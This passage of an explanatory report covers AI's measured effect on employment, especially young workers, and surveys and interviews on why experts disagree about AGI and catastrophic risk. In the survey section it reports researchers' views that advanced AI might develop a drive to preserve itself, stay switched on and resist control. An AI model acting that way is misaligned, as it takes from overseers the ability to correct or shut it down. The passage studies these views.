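The industries that lost the most jobs in November don't suggest that AI was the main cause. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI. A single month is also a poor guide, since payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

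Some firms have tried to measure AI's effect more directly by counting the layoffs that companies attribute to it. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers typically lay off each month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 such layoffs in 2025, according to the *Miami Herald*.

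These figures could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, and one of the Metaculus forecasters doubts that AI directly caused most of the layoffs blamed on it. But a company that quietly stops hiring graduates doesn't announce any layoffs, so its decision isn't counted.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Amodei's view of job losses comes from his own company, Anthropic. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He also found no occupation in which Claude handled every task. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he accepted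 that AI which automated innovation itself could change this.

### The dispute over young workers

McCrory did find that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had slowed. The argument about these young workers began in August 2025, when Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used monthly records from ADP, a company that handles payrolls for millions of American workers. In the November 2025 version, they reported that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

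The 16% decline is relative to employment in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and grew by 7% in the others, the relative decline would be 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies, so a struggling company that cut every kind of job would not produce this result.

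But interest rates had also risen quickly by late 2022, and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Companies usually cut back on junior staff before dismissing experienced ones, so these changes could also explain the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the pattern when they left out technology companies, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The early part of the decline is especially hard to blame on AI, because few companies were using ChatGPT seriously within months of its launch.

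Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much broader effect. In October 2025 they measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, using the government's monthly survey of households. Their index gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. For example, if clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the index would be 2%. They found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since the launch of ChatGPT than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

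The two results can both be right. If 3 million of America's roughly 160 million workers were aged 22 to 25 and in highly exposed jobs, and AI removed 16% of those jobs, it would affect 480,000 young people but only 0.3% of all employment. The Budget Lab's index could easily miss a loss that small. The household survey also includes few young people in any one occupation, so its estimates for them fluctuate. ADP's records are far larger, but cover only companies that use ADP.

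Later studies have not ended the dispute. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini at Harvard found that junior employment fell at US companies that adopted generative AI, relative to companies that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. An Anthropic study in March 2026 found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI than in 2022, but the result was barely statistically significant.

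There is therefore fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason, and little sign yet of job losses across the whole economy. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei and McCrory agree that young workers are the most vulnerable group but disagree about whether these workers' difficulties are an early sign of a crisis or a normal adjustment.

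### Predictions that have come due

| Prediction | When it falls due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Hassabis, January 2026: first effects on junior jobs and internships | End of 2026 | Probably right, though AI's share of the effect is uncertain |
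| McCrory, July 2026: AI won't noticeably raise unemployment within a year | July 2027 | Right so far |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and 10% to 20% unemployment | May 2026 to May 2030 | Has not happened; more than three years left |
| Metaculus: US employment up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035 | 2027 to 2035 | Too early to judge |
| Hinton, September 2025: massive unemployment | No date | Impossible to score |

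Only the earliest part of Amodei's range has passed. For unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, about ten million more Americans would have to become unemployed, or roughly 250,000 a month from now on. The figures for 2026 show no sign that such a rise has begun. But unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007, so a low rate in November 2026 doesn't rule out 10% by May 2030.

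## Why do experts who see the same evidence disagree?

Amodei and LeCun are no closer to agreeing, even though the benchmark scores, proofs and employment figures of 2026 are public. Experts might disagree because they use the same words for different things, focus on different kinds of task, or have different beliefs about how far a learned skill carries over to new work. Their employers and incomes may also affect what they believe, and who chooses to reply can distort survey results.

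Some of the spread in forecasts comes from individual experts being unsure of their own answers, rather than from disagreement between them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited. These interviews are the best source on researchers' reasons for their views. Seven participants had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Eight others had taken part in conference workshops on related topics, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations. The interviewers asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. The final group had seven researchers at frontier labs, four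 who used to work at one, nine academics (five of them PhD students) and five others.

Severin Field read the transcripts and sorted recurring ideas into categories. For questions with only a few possible answers, the team also gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and had it pick the participant's position or mark it as unclear. No second person sorted the ideas independently, so there is no measure of how often another reader would have chosen a different category.

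Seventeen participants described much the same future, in which AI tools first speed up programming, then agents take over parts of a research project while people set its direction, and finally agents run whole projects themselves. Participants disagreed about how hard it would be to reach that last stage and what would happen after it. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view expected scaling to continue until AI matched human AI researchers, while the others expected large obstacles.

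Sixteen of the 25 also expressed some doubt that progress would become explosive. At least three people must therefore have expected AI to match human researchers but doubted that explosive progress would follow, so dividing the group into believers and sceptics oversimplifies their views.

Most researchers at the labs thought the path to automated AI research was clear, while the academics' views varied more. With so few people, a difference like this can easily arise by chance. If nine of the 16 current lab researchers and academics thought the path was clear, and where they worked had no bearing on their views, five or more of the nine would still be among the seven lab researchers 29% of the time. The participants' explanations for the split are therefore more useful than its size.

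### Different definitions

The experts disagreed even though the interviewers gave them all the same definitions of the main terms, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain the disagreement. But even these definitions left room for confusion. Under them, any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models counted as automating AI research, and today's agents already meet that standard. One lab researcher saw self-improvement as a gradual process that had already begun, and complained that others treated it as something that somebody would suddenly get working one day.

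*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the technical literature, warns that researchers use the term "self-improvement" for different things. It could refer to a model that revises its own answer or to an agent that trains its successor. Two people can therefore agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether AI is improving itself.

Undefined terms cause similar trouble in surveys. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 51% of surveyed researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI or give a deadline, so someone could agree with the statement and still tell AAAI that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking about occupations rather than tasks moved the forecast by decades, so differences in wording can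 look like very large disagreements.

### Different tasks and different starting beliefs

Experts may generalise from the work they know best. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check its answers, so a mathematician has seen AI change their field in a year, while a roboticist has seen slower progress.

This explains some of the disagreement between fields, but less of the disagreement between prominent AI researchers, who mostly know about both the proofs and the robots. Fifteen of Field and colleagues' participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out an experiment and having a good idea for one. They often expected good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle more to tell the good ones from the bad. Optimists and sceptics agreed fairly well about what current models do badly, but not about whether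 more of the same training would fix it.

Amodei and Sutskever have the same disagreement about whether reinforcement learning on many tasks makes a model good at others. Evidence should eventually bring people's views closer together, but it can move them further apart first. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds on a claim equal their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

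Suppose Eve thinks there is a 50% chance that skills learned this way carry over to unfamiliar work, and Frank thinks the chance is 5%. A model then does well on an unfamiliar task, and both consider that result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Eve's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Frank's rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61. After two more results of the same strength, Eve is at 96% and Frank at 59%, so the gap has shrunk to 38 points.

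They may never agree if they interpret the result differently. If Frank suspects that the company trained its model on hundreds of similar tasks, he will expect the model to do well whether or not the claim is true, so his estimate will stay at 5%. Many sceptics respond to new records in mathematics in this way. They consider the evidence but don't think it bears on what they doubt.

### Workplace and access to unreleased models

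Participants in Field and colleagues' study suggested several reasons why experts in labs and universities disagree. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab. Once there, they see it improve faster than they had expected, and one participant said that years of arguments against further progress had turned out to be false. Participants also pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate.

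Academic scepticism is not necessarily neutral, because universities have pressures of their own. One participant said that an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being thought a crackpot. Another said that academics who don't criticise seem uninformed. A lab researcher thought that a university group could lose its funding for talking about AGI.

Location may matter too. A professor in China said that people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about applications. In the AI Impacts surveys, though, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did. The two don't necessarily conflict, because HLMI doesn't require an explosion, and the professor was describing online discussion and companies rather than a sample of researchers.

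Lab researchers may also have different evidence from other experts. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only four expected a public release. A year later, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

Six months of early access to a company's internal models can't explain why one researcher expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060. Field cites estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, internal models six months ahead of the public ones can handle tasks roughly 2.8 times as long. That might easily impress someone who uses them every day, but the advantage should disappear once the company releases the model.

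Some academics do seem to have caught up. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in November that recursive self-improvement had been an abstract and futuristic subject until recently (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). Conitzer now thinks it is plausible because of what frontier models can do in programming, mathematics and research, and their ability to work coherently for long periods.

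The four former lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path was, so inside experience doesn't convince everyone. But people with doubts may be more likely to leave. To separate the effect of working at a lab from the effect of who joins, someone would have to interview the same people before and after they changed jobs.

### Financial interest

If company leaders exaggerated to attract investors, they should have predicted much faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

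"Slightly" is a fair description of the error in forecasts of a few months, but 18 months is three times as long as six. If a forecast of AGI in five years were off by the same factor, AGI would take 15. Todd's comparison is good evidence that leaders' short-term forecasts are more than sales talk, but weak evidence about their long-term forecasts.

Employees have also supported measures that could hurt their companies. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. By August it had 1,224 signatures and formal endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Field. People who cared only about the value of their shares would have little obvious reason to sign.

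Financial interest can still explain why company leaders call for a slowdown. A slowdown that applied to everyone might protect the companies already in the lead, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the possibility that the leaders' later calls for restraint were a strategic retreat. They also risk little by supporting a slowdown that never happens, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make one unlikely. But if financial interest can explain both boasting about AI and asking to slow it down, it isn't much help in predicting what people will say.

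Financial interest is a weaker explanation when a researcher resigns. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Leaving a company worth around a trillion dollars is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't make the warning correct. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport) responds to similar warnings from Anthropic employees by denying that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

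### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed researchers about whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two thirds from academics. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. They expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

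The clusters overlapped considerably. Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. So at least a fifth agreed with both statements, which came from different clusters. A person can reasonably hold both views, taking a danger seriously while thinking that others exaggerate it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% knew at least fairly well what instrumental convergence is, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought that we could always just switch AI off, compared with 41% of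 the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research, but the links between familiarity and belief were weak. The strongest correlation between knowing a safety concept and holding a belief about AI risk was −0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who know these concepts from their work and are unusually worried, and they could have produced much of the link.

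Field also tested the idea more directly in the survey by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were about dangers from advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goals. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts. Respondents read for only a few minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. LeCun has argued about these risks in public for years and still considers the chance of catastrophe close to zero.

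### Do a few prominent people speak for the field?

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London wanted to know whether the public debate reflected what most AI researchers thought. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of those who answered worked at universities or research organisations.

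O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). According to Tech Brew (2025), the researchers concluded that a few powerful people were drowning out a wide range of views.

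The 3% excludes anyone who thinks there is a serious chance of extinction but worries more about fake videos, which already exist. In his own survey paper, Field cites an AI Impacts result that roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. Both figures could be right even if the same people had answered both surveys.

The size of a category also depends on how researchers group the answers. Karanam sorted the 3,718 answers by hand for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and says that subjective judgement affected the categories. Besides existential risk, 4% worried about controlling AI or matching it to human values, 2% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 2% about safety in general and 1% about people losing their power to act. Combined with existential risk, these would total up to 12% and form the largest worry on the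 list. The total would be somewhat lower if some answers fell into several categories. Combining malicious use with other misuse would create an even larger category.

The survey is therefore strong evidence that researchers have many different worries, but not that only 3% take extinction seriously. According to Karanam, that figure was about the same in universities and companies. This makes it less likely that fear of extinction comes mainly from working at an AI company, though the survey's "industry" category includes many ordinary businesses as well as frontier labs.

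Beliefs about AGI made more difference. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or control of AI as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Prominent people who expect AGI may be unusual in what they fear, but about half of the researchers also expected it, though they may have understood the term differently.

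### Who answers

All of these studies rely on a small share of the people contacted.

| Study | People contacted | Responses analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field and colleagues, interviews | 182 | 25 | 14% |
| Field, survey | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Their survey is the largest of the four but has the lowest share of usable responses, and a large sample doesn't remove nonresponse bias.

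Even a modest difference in willingness to respond can distort survey results. Suppose 30% of researchers are very worried about AI, and 8% of them answer a survey, compared with 4% of other researchers. The worried group will make up 46% of the responses.

The selection bias probably differs between studies. The interviews probably put off people who find talk of an intelligence explosion silly, and most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a fellowship programme that also supported the work. A general survey about AI and responsibility may attract people who care about social effects. But selection only affects the apparent size of each camp. It can't explain why Amodei and LeCun disagree, because they gave their opinions without being recruited for a survey.

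### People who changed their minds

The best-known change of mind was Hinton's in 2023. He left Google that spring and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He explained in other interviews that models like GPT-4 knew far more than any person despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, which had made him suspect that backpropagation was a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. He also pointed out that identical copies of a model can learn different things and share them at once by combining their weight changes, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly.

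Hinton had understood backpropagation and shared weights for decades, but he changed his mind when he saw how well they worked. LeCun knew the same facts and saw the same models but kept his view.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. By January 2026 they thought AI would probably be able to program autonomously in the early 2030s, and they expected superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo changed his forecast because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. A month later, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster again, so such revisions can go out of date quickly.

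Todd, who writes about AI but doesn't build it, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. When he checked his predictions for the end of 2026 that October, he found they had been too slow.

Hinton, Kokotajlo and Todd all changed their minds because AI did better or worse than they had expected, and none of them seems to have been persuaded by an opponent. This fits Field's experiment, in which the reading had a weak effect. But repeated surprises in the same direction can also mean that someone isn't adjusting enough, since a well-calibrated forecaster should be too slow about as often as too fast. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade in AI, wrote that rapid progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, however often she updated her predictions.

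### Words, facts and values

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AGI is already here | Verbal | Agreeing on a list of tasks |
| Whether AI is already improving itself | Mostly verbal | Saying which parts of the research people still do |
| Whether learned skills carry over to unfamiliar work | Factual | Tests that companies can't have trained for |
| Whether AI can produce major new research ideas | Factual | New methods that work in large models |
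| Whether displaced workers will find other jobs | Factual, but slow | Several years of employment records |
| How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide | Values | No measurement can settle it |

Asking both people what they expect a system to do next year helps show whether their dispute is about words. If their predictions match, they disagree only about what to call the system.

Some of Field and colleagues' participants named evidence that would change their minds. One lab researcher proposed watching for agents that could complete software tasks that take people 40 hours. At the rate the researcher assumed, that would happen around spring 2027, although tests that long are hard to build. A PhD student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas proposed watching for AI to invent a new way to train models after pretraining and show that it works in a model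 with about 30 billion parameters. The student expected advances of this kind within one or two years. Owen and Bye tested agents on a similar task in October 2026, and the agents failed to match a recent human method, but the student's deadline is autumn 2027.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent. That is plausible for estimates of the odds of disaster, but people who agree on the odds can still want different things. Suppose two researchers both think that faster AI development carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and would probably bring cures for several diseases ten years sooner. One has a child with one of those diseases and wants to go ahead, while the other thinks nobody has the right to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

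In Field's survey, about 51% of researchers wanted people to build AGI soon or as fast as possible, while 49% preferred to wait or never build it. Some would change their answer if they learned that AI was safer or more dangerous than they thought, but others might not.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their text and pictures. A better model might make that permission more valuable or less necessary, but it can't settle whether companies have a duty to ask for it.
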